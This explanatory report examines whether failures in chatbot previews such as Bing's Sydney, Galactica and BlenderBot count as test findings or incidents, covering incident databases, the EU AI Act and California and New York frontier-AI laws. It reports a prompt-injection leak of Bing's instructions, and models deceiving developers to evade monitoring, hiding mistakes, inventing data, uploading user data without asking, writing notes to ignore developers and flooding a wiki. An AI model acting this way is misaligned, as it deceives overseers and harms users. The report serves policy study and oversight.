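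The monitor has an entry on the Bing preview about Kevin Liu, the student who got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. The OECD's *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023) classifies this as an incident, though it notes that nobody had reported physical harm or a legal violation. The machine-written explanation starts with wrong answers that "could lead to harm", which would fit a hazard, then cites "direct harm caused by misinformation". It says little about the leaked instructions, the subject of the entry. Under the AI Incident Database's guide, a demonstrated weakness that nobody has used to do damage is generally an "issue".

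The explanation for Galactica has a similar weakness. The OECD entry refers to a violation of "the obligation to provide truthful information". Perset and Aranda's definition covers breaches of legal obligations that protect people's rights, but the entry does not identify any law that required Galactica to be truthful.

Sometimes the monitor's explanation for a label doesn't match the event. The OECD's *Meta AI Misinformation on Trump Assassination Attempt* describes how Meta's assistant wrongly denied that someone had tried to kill Donald Trump, but it justifies the label by citing "wrongful content removal", which is a different complaint. The OECD marks such text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as its official view. A label from the monitor is weak evidence that a failure meets the OECD's definition, though it is good evidence that the press covered the failure.

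### Why private tests leave no record

Both collections depend on what other people publish. The monitor takes its events from news outlets. The AI Incident Database accepts more types of source, including court filings and company disclosures. But Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that its editors often cannot learn how a system worked or how many people it harmed, and they expect some facts to be missing even where the law requires companies to report.

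Anyone could read Gupta's complaint on Microsoft's forum in November 2022, but the OECD's monitor does not search support forums. The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it will probably record later coverage as a separate event. The first articles about Gupta appeared about three months after the post. The AI Incident Database could have accepted the post itself as a source, but someone would have had to find and submit it.

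Chosen testers' findings are even less likely to appear in either collection, since most of these testers have promised not to publish them. The rules on harm would exclude many of the findings anyway. If a chemist discovers that an unreleased model can help design a weapon, and the developer fixes the model before any harm occurs, the discovery doesn't count as an incident. The Google employee's warning about Bard's diving advice did become public, but it would count as an issue because it described a danger rather than harm that had occurred.

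Incident databases reasonably leave out most test failures, because listing every bad reply from every unfinished model would make them useless. But together, the two filters make little-publicized tests look safer than they were. The Bing preview has at least four incident records and the India tests apparently have none, although the chatbot insulted users in both places and told them they were wrong. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to turn incident counts into safety rates without knowing how many people used each system. They also expect wealthy countries and English-language reporting to be overrepresented, which may partly explain why American and European users of the same bot received so much more attention.

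The OECD is developing a form that lets people submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Such a form might have helped Gupta, who was trying to report Sydney to someone and, unlike most trusted testers, was not bound by a confidentiality agreement.

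## What the law counts as testing and as deployment

Laws in the European Union and California now require some AI companies to report serious failures to a public authority, and a New York law will do so from January 2027. None of these laws existed when Microsoft and Meta ran their previews in 2022 and early 2023. If they had, Bing's waitlisted preview would probably have counted as a release, while tests by selected experts probably would not have. Companies would rarely have had to report rude or false replies at any stage, because the duty to report covers events such as deaths and serious injuries.

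### What counts as a release in the European Union

The EU's AI Act does not define deployment. Most of its duties depend on whether a company has supplied a system to the European market. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, distinguishes three acts:

- **Making available on the market** means supplying an AI system or general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.
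- **Placing on the market** means making it available in the EU for the first time.
- **Putting into service** means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or using it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose.

A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. A bank that gives its staff a chatbot is a deployer, but someone at home who asks Bing where a film is showing is not. The relevant term for consumer chatbots is therefore usually "placing on the market".

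A free preview can meet this definition, which requires neither a finished product nor a minimum number of users. The company must supply the chatbot as part of a commercial activity, but it need not sell the chatbot itself. Microsoft charged nothing for the Bing preview, but it moved people up the waitlist if they made Bing their default search engine, which was plainly commercial. Microsoft is American, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that the rules on general-purpose AI models also cover providers outside the EU.

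A research demo is more likely to fall outside the Act, which exempts systems developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Meta could have claimed this exemption for BlenderBot 3 because it wanted the public's conversations as research data. But Meta also offered the bot for entertainment, which makes it hard to argue that research was the sole purpose. Galactica was meant to help scientists, but its website was open to anyone and Meta advertised it as a writing tool.

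### Why tests on the public are different

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. A company can therefore test a chatbot in its own laboratory without following the Act, although other EU law still applies. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

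The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, a copy of one of the Act's explanatory passages, this testing is treated separately because lawmakers wanted to help companies develop high-risk systems faster but recognized that the tests could have consequences for the people involved. For example, if a company tests a hiring program on real applicants instead of imaginary ones, somebody may miss out on a job.

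Article 60 sets the conditions for real-world tests of high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The July 2026 amendments extended the article to some products already subject to EU safety law, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products. A chatbot for general conversation or web search usually belongs to none of these categories.

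A company that wants to run an Article 60 test must send a plan to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on the market. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six months if it explains why it needs the extra time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

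Participants must give informed consent before the test begins. Under Article 61, the company has to tell them:

- the purpose of the test, its expected duration and any inconvenience it may cause;
- that they may refuse to take part or leave at any time without giving a reason;
- how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded;
- the test's identification number and whom to contact.

The company must date and document the consent and give participants a copy. Anyone who leaves the test can demand that the company permanently delete their personal data. A law enforcement test may go ahead without consent if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must not have any negative effect on the people involved.

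If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and immediately reduce the danger. If it cannot reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the test. It is also liable under existing law for any damage.

The Bing preview would have fallen well short of these standards, because Microsoft's announcement gave no end date and its guide did not mention hostile replies. Users in India knew even less. If Microsoft had followed Article 61 there, Deepa Gupta would have had the name of someone responsible for Sydney instead of having to post on a general support forum.

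However, Microsoft could not have used Article 60 for an ordinary chatbot, because the article covers only high-risk systems. A real-world test avoids counting as a release only if it meets all the conditions of Article 60 or takes place in a regulatory sandbox, a trial supervised by a public authority. The maker of an ordinary chatbot therefore has only the sandbox option. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists August 2, 2027, as the deadline for member states to have at least one sandbox running.

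The company may still try its chatbot on the public, but if it has made the chatbot available, it must follow the rules for released systems. These rules are fairly light for the chatbot itself. The European Commission (2025) explained that the main one is to tell people that they are not talking to a human. It added that most AI systems, an estimated 85 percent when it first proposed the law, face no requirements under the Act. The Act therefore requires a company to get documented consent before trying a hiring program on applicants, but not before trying a chatbot on the public, however many people use it.

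### Whether a beta version counts

The European Commission has not directly said in its main public explanations whether a beta release counts as placing a model on the market. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain when a company places a general-purpose model on the market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) lists the Commission's examples, including a model in a chatbot that people can use through a website. The Commission's *General FAQ* refers to the first availability of a model through downloads, cloud services, applications "or other means", but does not mention beta versions.

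Compliance Kit's *Placing on the Market (EU AI Act)* says that a beta available to outsiders counts as placing on the market. Compliance Kit is a compliance vendor and notes that it is not a law firm, so its opinion carries little weight by itself. But the opinion fits the Act's wording, since "use" and "free of charge" describe most public betas.

The Act excludes testing before release, and a company could reply that its beta qualifies. But the exclusion ends once the company places the system on the market. If giving the beta to the public is the first supply for use, the exclusion no longer applies, even if the company calls the beta a test. The case is harder when a small group of testers works only to find faults, because the company can argue that it is obtaining a service from them rather than supplying the market.

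A company can place a model on the market without giving outsiders direct access to it. The Commission's FAQ counts a model as placed on the market when a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it provides to others, or in ways that affect people's rights. An employees-only trial is therefore not automatically exempt, though merely having staff test a chatbot would not seem to fit this description.

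None of this guidance is binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, and the Commission expects to judge each case on its facts. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* advises reading the examples together with the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules.

### Serious incidents and current dates

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

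- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider of a high-risk system on the market must report such an incident as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused it or probably did. Article 73 also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident.

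| Type of incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of EU law | 2 days |

The same article governs incidents in real-world tests, so an incident can be reportable even if the company has not placed the system on the market.

A separate duty to report serious incidents is more important for well-known chatbots. It applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must report to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to the rule quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a form for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

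Some duties for these models begin before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen during training. The notification is about the model's size, though, so the Commission would not learn from it how the chatbot behaves with testers.

The AI Act applies in stages, and lawmakers postponed some stages in July 2026. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies. The general start date of August 2, 2026, did not change, and the European Commission (2026) confirmed that most of the rules and its own enforcement powers would apply from that day. Leaseurope, a trade association, lists the new dates for high-risk systems.

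| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems built into products |

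Articles 60 and 73 concern high-risk systems, so they will probably matter most after the last two dates. The incident-reporting duty for models with systemic risk already applies.

### "Deploy" in California and New York

In the United States, the states have acted before Congress to regulate frontier AI. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to do so, but none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

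California enacted SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the act, defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model so that it can use, change or copy the model or build it into other software. The definition exempts access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

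New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's law. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers change it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definition of "deploy" and the same exception as California's law. Under an earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, a developer's own use of a model was also deployment, which could have included trials on employees. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

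A developer that deploys a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one must publish a transparency report no later than the release. The report must include the model's intended uses and restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The exception for evaluation therefore lets a company show a model to testers before it has written any of the report.

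Both laws cover only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. A common rule of thumb puts the number at about six for each of the model's weights and each token of training text. For the largest version of Galactica, one pass through its training texts would have taken about

6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.06 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7.6 × 10²²

calculations. Meta would have had to repeat the training more than 1,300 times to reach the American threshold. Two passes, however, would have exceeded 10²³, the level at which the European Commission generally treats a model that writes text as general-purpose. A model like Galactica could therefore have duties in Europe and none under the two state laws.

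### Critical safety incidents

The event that developers must report in California and New York is a "critical safety incident". Both texts list four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
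4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

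According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some of these categories to cases that actually cause harm. The fourth has no such condition, but it applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a model disables its monitoring in a test researchers built to see whether it would, that is a test finding, but the same act during ordinary staff use could be a reportable incident.

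Neither law limits incident reporting to deployed models. The reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. California's reporting duties are broader than its legislators' description of incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment.

Developers have 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. In New York they will have 72 hours to tell a new office in the Department of Financial Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

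Members of the public can also report incidents, but both states exempt developers' reports from public records laws. Yearly summaries are due from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York, and their information about incidents will be anonymous. These reports will therefore add little about individual cases to public databases.

### Applying the laws to three kinds of trial

Suppose all these laws were in force and a company tried out a general-purpose chatbot in the EU, California and New York, using a model large enough to be covered by the American rules. The answers below are the most likely ones, but no authority has ruled on these examples.

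| Trial | Placed on the EU market? | Deployed under the state laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Selected testers under contract | Probably not | Probably not |
| Waitlisted public preview | Probably | Probably |
| Live experiment on unaware users | Probably, if the system is new to the EU | Probably, but the exception is arguable |

**Selected testers.** OpenAI's outside experts on GPT-4 fit the exceptions well. OpenAI paid most of them to look for faults, so evaluation was clearly the primary purpose, and probing a model for weaknesses is different from using it for its intended purpose in daily life. That changes if the testers also rely on the system, because a contract and a short list of testers are not enough to make a release an evaluation. Anthropic chose the organizations that received Claude Mythos Preview, but it gave them the model so they could repair their own software, so this probably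 counts as deployment in California.

**A waitlisted preview.** Microsoft promoted the new Bing for everyday tasks. In Europe, a company's advertising helps establish a system's intended purpose, so Microsoft would have struggled to argue that the preview was only a test. The waitlist would not have changed this, because the people who got in were using the product.

The American exception is more open to argument, because Microsoft also wanted feedback and changed the chatbot daily in response. But "primary" implies that one purpose outweighed the others, and Microsoft seems mainly to have been launching a product, since it promised to admit millions of people and rewarded them for switching search engines.

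The American duties would have fallen on OpenAI, because the laws regulate the company that trained the model. Microsoft was a third party that combined GPT-4 with its own software. OpenAI could have called the first handover in 2022 an evaluation, but that argument would have been much weaker once Microsoft was offering the model to preview users. OpenAI would then have owed a transparency report by February 2023, but it did not publish its account of GPT-4's risks until March.

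Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a company could not run a secret flight or A/B test on a high-risk system, because the participants would not have given consent. The Act does not require that consent for a general chatbot, but supplying a new system to unsuspecting users, even in a small trial, appears to count as making it available.

A given system is placed on the market only once, so an update to a chatbot already on sale, such as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, may not count as a new release. The European definition also covers only the EU market. It would have excluded Microsoft's flight in India, so a company could try a chatbot on people elsewhere before it had any duties in Europe. The American definition of "deploy" does not mention where the third party is, but that does not settle how far a state law applies abroad.

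The American exception is harder to apply to A/B tests, because their purpose is evaluation. If the developer's purpose determines whether the exception applies, a secret experiment may fit it better than an open preview does, and the company that tells its users least has the lightest duties. The experiment is deployment if the users' purpose is what counts, since they came for answers. The wording seems to refer to the reason for giving access, which favors the developer. But if every live experiment were exempt, a company could avoid the transparency rules by calling a launch an experiment. A court would have good reason to read the exception narrowly, particularly if the test measured whether customers liked the product and not how the model behaved.

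Even if OpenAI's April 2025 update counted as deployment, a transparency report would be due only if the company had "substantially modified" the model. Large developers choose how to judge this and must explain their method in a published safety framework. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it might well have concluded that no report was required.

None of these laws required a review like the one Microsoft skipped in India. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board carried out such reviews under a private agreement with OpenAI.

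### Would the replies have been reportable?

A serious event can be reportable even if the model never left the company, and a trial that counts as deployment may produce no reportable events. The table applies the definitions of harm to events from the earlier cases and two imagined ones, on the assumption that the EU's reporting duty covers the system or model involved.

| Event | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California or New York? |
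|---|---|---|
| Sydney insults Gupta | No, on the known facts | No |
| Galactica invents a reference | No, unless serious harm follows | No |
| Bing accuses a reporter of murder | Possibly | No |
| Someone with an eating disorder follows a chatbot's advice and becomes seriously ill | Probably | Probably not |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring during staff use | Not by itself | Possibly |

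Neither the rudeness Gupta reported nor Kevin Roose's lost night of sleep is serious harm to health. Bing's threats against Marvin von Hagen and Seth Lazar sounded worse, and the American laws include extortion among the crimes that can contribute to a catastrophic risk. But the chatbot could not carry out its threats, and nothing about them suggested 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

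European law is less clear about the false accusation against Matt O'Brien, the Associated Press reporter. A breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident even if nobody is injured, and EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate. A regulator might therefore object to an invented claim linking a named person to a murder. But it would have to find a breach of the law, and a false reply may not always be one.

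The reply that celebrated hunger is the best example of ordinary chatbot text that could reach the European threshold. If a real patient had followed such advice and needed hospital treatment, the chatbot might have led "indirectly" to serious harm to health, whether the patient was in an A/B test or the full rollout. The company would still have to learn about the illness and connect it to the conversation. In California the same illness would probably not count, because nobody would have stolen the model or lost control of it.

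OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model made false reports to users. Those reports do not clearly meet the American definition either, which concerns deceiving the developer to defeat its controls. The 2026 cybersecurity tests in which models reached outside systems come closer. Those models exceeded their intended limits, but the event would be reportable only if it also caused injury, led to catastrophic harm or involved the kind of deception the laws describe.

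Other laws may still apply to less serious harm. The AI Act leaves EU consumer protection, product safety and data protection rules in place, and companies must obey applicable EU law even during tests that the Act excludes. A person falsely accused of a crime in a chatbot's output may therefore have a claim under data protection or defamation law, even if the company does not have to report the accusation as an incident.

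## Arguments over whether a preview failure is a finding or an incident

The law seldom requires companies to report what their chatbots say to preview users, so whether a failure counts as a finding or an incident has mostly been a matter of argument. Microsoft and OpenAI have defended these failures as the kind of problem a test should find. Critics respond that the users were members of the public, and that a company whose product abuses or misleads them has caused an incident. There is also a good case for using both labels, because a developer can learn from the same exchange that harmed a user.

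### The case for a test finding

In February 2023, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab" and that a company has to test it with people, according to *Safeguarding AI* (Barrett and Hendrix, 2023). He told NPR that Microsoft had fully expected to find a handful of situations in which Bing's chatbot did not work properly and did not regret the release, GBH reported. On this view, the bot's insults showed that the test was working. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, expressed the same view when he told the columnist Kevin Roose that theirs was "exactly the sort of conversation we need to be having", according to Fortune (2023).

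OpenAI turned this view into a doctrine called iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system, watches how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI improves gradually, today's system is enough like tomorrow's for the lessons to carry over, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had written earlier, after two years of giving outside developers access to its models, that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. A team that wrongly predicts what people will do with a model will also test it for the wrong things.

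OpenAI's best example comes from internal use in 2026. Some employees were using a new model that could work alone for long periods, and it took unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model and added software that could interrupt it. The company then restored limited access and reported that doing better on the new tests had led to safer behavior in real use. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is specific, and it describes the company using a finding to change a system before more people got it. The example supports small, closely watched trials much better than it supports large public previews.

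Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance program at Oxford, said iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time (Nolan, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, 2025). Microsoft's experience with Sydney fits this point, because the Bing team could learn little about how GPT-4 would behave from uneventful results with older models.

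Speed was part of the argument too. *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs* (Mims, 2023) reports that Sarah Bird, a leader on Microsoft's responsible AI team, said the company's leaders had felt "enormous urgency" to be first because others might build the technology less responsibly. That concern may have been sincere, but Microsoft also had a commercial motive. It estimated that every percentage point of search traffic it took from Google could bring in $2 billion a year in advertising, and one of its vice presidents told staff that top executives wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands "at a very high speed", as Barrett and Hendrix noted.

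Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accepts iterative deployment but objects to where the company now puts the burden of proof. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, and then released it in steps. The company later described this as excessive caution. Brundage, who had helped plan the release, replied that it was a good example of iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step. He wrote on X that OpenAI now seemed to want overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would act, and otherwise to "just keep shipping".

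His complaint exposes a weakness in the defense of previews. If every failure is useful information, no failure can count against the decision to release, and even a very bad preview looks very productive. The defense holds only if some result would have made the company stop, but Microsoft had promised to expand its preview before it had any results.

### The case for an incident

In *Safeguarding AI*, written for the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, Paul Barrett and Justin Hendrix called it unacceptable to use the public as "guinea pigs" for a product that could disrupt people's lives, on the theory that the company would fix the defects later. They wanted companies to test mainly in the laboratory, release a system only after proving it safe and effective for its intended use, and treat monitoring after release as a supplement. The center repeated the advice a year later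 in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), after current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and told Nolan that no other industry would be allowed to do it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Mims in 2023 that new drugs, vehicles and even advertisements have to meet standards before they reach the public, and that AI had no such standards.

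These critics have two complaints, one about harm and one about consent. The psychologist Celeste Kidd explained the first. Her research suggests that people learning about something new quickly form a lasting opinion. If a chatbot misinforms them while they are forming it, fixing the chatbot later may not correct what they believe. She compared the previews to putting a possible carcinogen in the drinking water to see whether it causes cancer.

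The comparison fits some trials better than others on the question of consent. People can't easily avoid their drinking water, but Bing's preview users had volunteered to try something unfinished and could stop whenever they liked. The comparison fits better for the Bing users in India and the ChatGPT customers in OpenAI's A/B test, who had not signed up for a test. Users also can't consent on behalf of other people, such as the politician Marietje Schaake, whom BlenderBot 3 called a terrorist in a chat with her colleague.

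The demand for proof of safety is harder to defend. Riedl himself thought that nobody could stop chatbots from making things up with the technology of the time, so a company that strictly followed Barrett and Hendrix would have released no chatbot at all in 2023, though they might have accepted that outcome. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, asked for less. He thought Microsoft should have kept its bot in the lab a little longer (WFAE, 2023).

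Louise Matsakis of the news site Semafor wanted companies to be "loudly talking about the shortcomings" of their chatbots. She did not think they had to take down chatbots that misbehave, or even suppress most of their strange replies, but she objected to Microsoft's early silence about the India tests. Microsoft answered that it was still testing and collecting feedback. Its president, Brad Smith, had also written that its experts had studied the possible harms before the launch. Neither answer addresses her complaint about what Microsoft told people. A sentence in the preview guide about hostile replies in India would have taken little effort and might have made the later ones less of a shock.

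Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, defended the public experiment, but his reasoning supports Matsakis's argument. He told Mims he preferred that Microsoft run it rather than a startup, because Microsoft would at least fix problems once the press coverage got bad enough. There was no press coverage in India. If companies fix faults because of publicity, a company that keeps its trials quiet faces much less pressure to fix them.

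### How many conversations a test needs

Part of the disagreement is about numbers. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000. If the conversations are independent, the chance that *n* of them will show the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

With 5,000 test conversations the chance is about 39 percent, so the testers will probably miss it. A million conversations will show it about

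1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

times.

| Conversations | Chance of seeing the fault at least once | Expected number of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 100 |

This is the best argument for testing with outsiders. Barrett and Hendrix reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made it informally in February 2023, saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do. But the last column shows how many people the chatbot insulted or misled, and that number grows steadily while the benefit levels off. Going from 30,000 conversations to a million raises the chance of finding this fault by five percentage points and affects about 97 more conversations.

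A larger trial will also find rarer faults. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations has only a 3 percent chance of appearing in 30,000 conversations and a 63 percent chance of appearing in a million. But however rare the fault, a trial large enough to have a 95 percent chance of finding it will produce about three cases on average. A company that admits people gradually and stops at the first report can therefore expect to find most faults after they have affected only a few people.

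The company learns of a fault only if someone reports it and someone else reads the report. If this happens for only one affected user in ten, the company needs 300,000 conversations for the same 95 percent chance of finding out, and about 30 of them will go wrong. If nobody acts on complaints, as seems to have happened with Deepa Gupta's, adding users mainly increases the number of people harmed.

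The same calculation partly supports Mehdi, who spoke of a handful of bad cases among a million testers. If that means five cases, and each tester had one conversation, 5,000 ordinary test conversations would have had about a 2.5 percent chance of producing at least one. But testers don't have to behave like ordinary users. If arguing with the bot raised the rate to one in 100, 300 arguments would have had a 95 percent chance. The one-in-100 rate is invented, though several users did get hostile replies simply by contradicting the bot. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, and 5,000 chats by ten colleagues with similar habits are a much weaker test than 5,000 chats by strangers.

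### The case for both

Several people have assumed that a preview failure is both a finding and an incident, though few have argued it at length. After Meta withdrew Galactica, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng wrote that each of the field's toxic chatbots and other failures had been "a chance to learn from the incident and get better". In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, he also recommended limited-access trials before a public demo, and thought it fair to hold large companies to a higher standard because they can get a new product to so many people. OpenAI described its employees' trouble with the long-running model as "incidents" and then turned them into tests.

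"Finding" refers to what the developer learned and "incident" to what happened to somebody, so one failure can be both. When Bing's chatbot looked up Marvin von Hagen and threatened to report him to the authorities, Microsoft got evidence that search results about a user could make the bot hostile. Von Hagen also received a threat that named him, and he would have received it even if Microsoft had learned nothing from it.

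A failure can therefore be a finding or an incident without being both. Galactica's invented references were findings, but nobody is known to have suffered from them. In an A/B test, a reply that pleased a user and later did serious harm would be an incident, but it might appear in the company's data only as a thumbs-up. Gupta's complaint of abuse apparently led to no finding, because the people building Sydney don't seem to have read it.

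The two labels also call for different responses. After a finding, a company should reproduce the fault, fix it and test again. After an incident, it owes the person affected something, perhaps an explanation or a correction, and it owes a warning to people still using the product. In February 2023 Microsoft quickly made an engineering change, capping the length of chats, but this did nothing for Matt O'Brien, the reporter whom the bot had linked to a murder.

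Someone who accepts both labels can avoid calling every failed test an incident by asking whether the failure affected anyone outside the development team, regardless of whether the company had launched the product. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports on its models' misbehavior. Fried and Sabin (2026) called all six cases incidents in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, while OpenAI called them instances of misalignment in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. One model tried to hide its mistakes during training and invented missing historical data. That was a finding, since as far as the reports show it affected nobody outside the company. Other models put a user's data on public file-hosting sites without asking, which is much closer to an incident, even if no harm followed.

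In the rules it published in November 2026, OpenAI calls employees' use of a model "internal deployment", so it does not treat "testing" and "deployment" as opposites.

### Hiding behind the word "preview"

A company can use the word "preview" to get the benefits of a launch while asking the public to judge the product as an experiment. Google's leaders reportedly expected the public to do so when they called Bard experimental. Defenders of previews can answer that the word is an honest warning, and often it is. The warning is more convincing if the company also behaves like a tester, by limiting the number of users, telling them what has already gone wrong and passing their complaints to someone who can switch the system off.

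A more recent case suggests that how a company classifies a failure can affect whether it tells the public. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, wrote thousands of posts on a German wiki for software developers that hardly anyone had edited in ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) put the number at roughly 17,000. OpenAI did not disclose the episode, which outside researchers revealed in September. The company said it had treated the posts as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared. It had handled its models' break-in at Hugging Face as a security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

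Companies have long had procedures for security incidents, which normally include working out who was affected and whom to inform. OpenAI had no comparable public procedure for misalignment until eleven days after it acknowledged the wiki posts. The distinction between a finding and an incident may not be the whole explanation, since The Next Web also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face.

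The label would matter less if a company's duties began before release. In May 2023, Microsoft's Brad Smith endorsed licenses for "highly capable" models, under which a company would notify the government when it began testing, share the results, and report unexpected problems after release. Under such a system, a company would gain little by calling a launch a test. Barrett and Hendrix were skeptical, because companies often praise regulation that they don't expect to happen. They had some reason to be, since Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India the year before without review.

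### Too many reports, or too few tests

If every odd reply counted as an incident, registers would receive more reports than people could review. A chatbot with ten million conversations a day and a fault in one of every 10,000 would generate 1,000 reports a day about that fault alone. Readers would soon stop looking, and serious cases would be hard to find among replies that were merely rude.

The remedy is to group and sort reports, as OpenAI does. It found 27 cases in which an unreleased model had put instructions to itself in its own notes, including directions to ignore its developers, and covered them all in one report. Under its new rules, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff assign it to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin explain that OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex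 cases, which usually involve other companies, will take longer. The company says it leans toward publishing even when it isn't sure a case is important.

Sorting reports this way would keep a register readable, but OpenAI decides what goes in. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders within the company. The published description covers reports from staff and offers nothing obvious to a user in Gupta's position. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Axios that the industry still has no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure.

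The strongest objection is that strict duties could discourage companies from testing with outsiders at all. A company worried about faster competitors might skip the preview if it had to file a report after each bad one. A fault that 30,000 conversations would probably have revealed, by the arithmetic above, would then reach everybody on launch day.

However, companies have strong reasons to keep testing. Real conversations help them improve their models, and Lambert said that competitors without such data have to spend hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars on a worse substitute. Filing a report costs little by comparison. Skipping the preview also wouldn't spare a company from reporting if the same duty applied after launch, when there would be more users and more to report. Companies would have a reason to skip previews if the law punished preview failures more harshly than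 later ones, or treated each report as an admission of fault.

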